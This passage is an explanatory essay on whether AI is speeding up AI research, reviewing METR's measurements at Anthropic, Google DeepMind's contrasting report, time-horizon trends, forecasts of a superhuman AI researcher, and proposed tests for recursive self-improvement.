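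In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is closer to the task share that matters for an explosion, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

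### How much faster researchers are

The best way to measure how AI affects researchers' speed is to choose at random when they may use it. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

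Today's models are far better, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps now. But it showed that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect, so surveys are hard to trust. In a later METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff gave the fourfold figure. METR (2026) concluded in May that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was weak evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

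### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of the pace of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many test results into one score, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), reports that the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

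The result depends on how the analysis treats the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its staff.

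METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. (Four-fifths of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7.) They stress that this requires making each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, staff would have to be about five times as productive, which is surprisingly close to the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Both numbers are rough, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

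Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion that changes in the growth of training compute don't explain the acceleration. The index consists mainly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, and a doubling in points per year might not be a doubling on another scale of intelligence.

METR's figure also doesn't show whether the acceleration could sustain itself, which is the question behind the 15% threshold. To be self-sustaining, it would have to continue after compute and human staff stopped growing, and both are still growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts somewhat in favour of an explosion. But if a shortage of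 compute limited research to six times its old pace, as one estimate from manufacturing implied, the limit might be hard to see while progress was only 1.7 times as fast.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this claim was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

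### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

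This is the clearest case of high output without a faster pace. But if improvements were becoming harder to find, AI might still have helped researchers keep up a pace that would otherwise have fallen.

That could partly explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader of the laboratory, sounded so different a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, reports that in an interview published on 29 November he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may also have meant newer models than the October report covered. A multi-year index is better evidence than an interview remark, but it would be slow to show an acceleration that had just begun.

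### Time horizons and tests that run out

Time horizons, another common measure of progress, have grown exponentially for years, and recent growth looks faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. This implies that annual growth has risen from about 4.5-fold to between six- and eightfold.

Ord considers time horizons a poor measure of an intelligence explosion, because they behave like the average time between failures. Suppose an AI has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work:

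| Chance of failure in each hour | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 hours |
| 1% | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 693 hours |
| 0 | no finite value |

The horizon grows about a hundredfold when the AI's hourly success rate rises only from 90% to 99.9%. An AI that never failed would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea. Another system might do the same tasks with far less compute.

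Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, though this brings back the uncertainty about self-reports.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure as they did. Results also differ by type of work. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

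Choosing what to work on next may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about this with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 models made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This counts against the idea that research judgement will always need people. But the test covers single decisions, and a research programme also depends on hundreds of choices fitting together over months.

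### What forecasters make of it

METR's assessment had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. In November 2026, the group forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues explain that all the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

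| What the forecast extends | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

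The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data about one company. Lifland and colleagues' full model also did badly before they adjusted it, since even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as METR's figures imply. Keeping only the runs that match those figures is a reasonable way to use new information, but the result then depends on a small and unusual subset of runs. The February date moves later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

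METR is uncertain how much Anthropic's pace has risen, which makes AI's effect on progress uncertain too. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.24 if the pace had risen to only 1.3 times its old level, and by a factor of 2.6 if the pace had tripled.

These forecasts are precise enough to test. If, by the end of 2027, no company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecasters' main expectation will have been wrong. That would be evidence against a fast explosion from present methods. It would not show that Good's mechanism is impossible, just as his own missed date didn't.

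Cunningham and colleagues cite a study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 8%. METR's estimate of a doubling makes the superforecasters' figure look low, though it doesn't settle whether the rate will triple.

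### Better thinking or more of it

None of these measures separates the quality of AI's thinking from its speed and quantity. Two results in mathematics from late 2026 show how hard it is to separate them.

On 26 October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is one of the longest in mathematics, at about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff finished the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

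Speed and numbers seem to explain this result, because people had already found the main ideas. If a human expert needed a week to translate each page, 50 experts would need almost six years. But repairing a faulty argument can take mathematical insight, and an agent without enough of it would have got stuck however fast it worked.

A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers in nearly the same way as the determinant. The proofs establish that no method can calculate the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

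Experts had failed at this for more than four decades, so the result is evidence of superhuman research ability, but it doesn't show how much of that ability comes from the quality of the AI systems' thinking. Suppose that people had spent a total of 1,000 years of work on the problem. A thousand copies of an equally able mind, each running 50 times as fast, could do that much work in about a week. Copies could also try thousands of unpromising approaches that no human mathematician would risk a career on.

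A better test would give an older model more and more time and copies to work on a problem that a newer model can solve. If the older model eventually solved it, the newer model's advantage was at least partly speed or efficiency. If the older model's success rate levelled off near zero, the newer model was probably better in quality, though the older one might still have succeeded with more time.

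We also can't tell from mathematics whether AI's gains are general, because proofs are unusually easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. Like Nordhaus's tests, the survey is mainly evidence about the recent past.

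### Measurements that are still missing

A more capable AI system isn't necessarily better at producing further improvements. Liu and colleagues distinguish the system that gets better from the "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects the changes. If people keep using the same improver, they may get a series of better systems without recursion.

Developers could test for recursion by having two successive models each improve the same starting system, with the same compute and no human help, and then comparing the results on problems chosen in advance. If the newer model produced the better system, and this happened again in later generations, Good's loop would be working. The loop would be failing at its central step, in which better models become better at improving AI systems, if newer models only wrote better programs for customers.

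The companies already have other useful figures. Tadepalli found that knowing how fast efficiency grows on fixed tasks would reduce the uncertainty most. Cunningham and colleagues ask for that figure too, and for each company's spending on staff, experiments and AI labour. They also propose that a company give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, to test whether compute will limit automated research. Using AI workers would make this experiment cheaper. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

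Ord would add the generation time, and suggests that governments might require companies to report it, especially for the main training run and the later stage in which models learn from checkable rewards. A series of these reports would show whether generation times were still getting shorter or had begun to approach a minimum.
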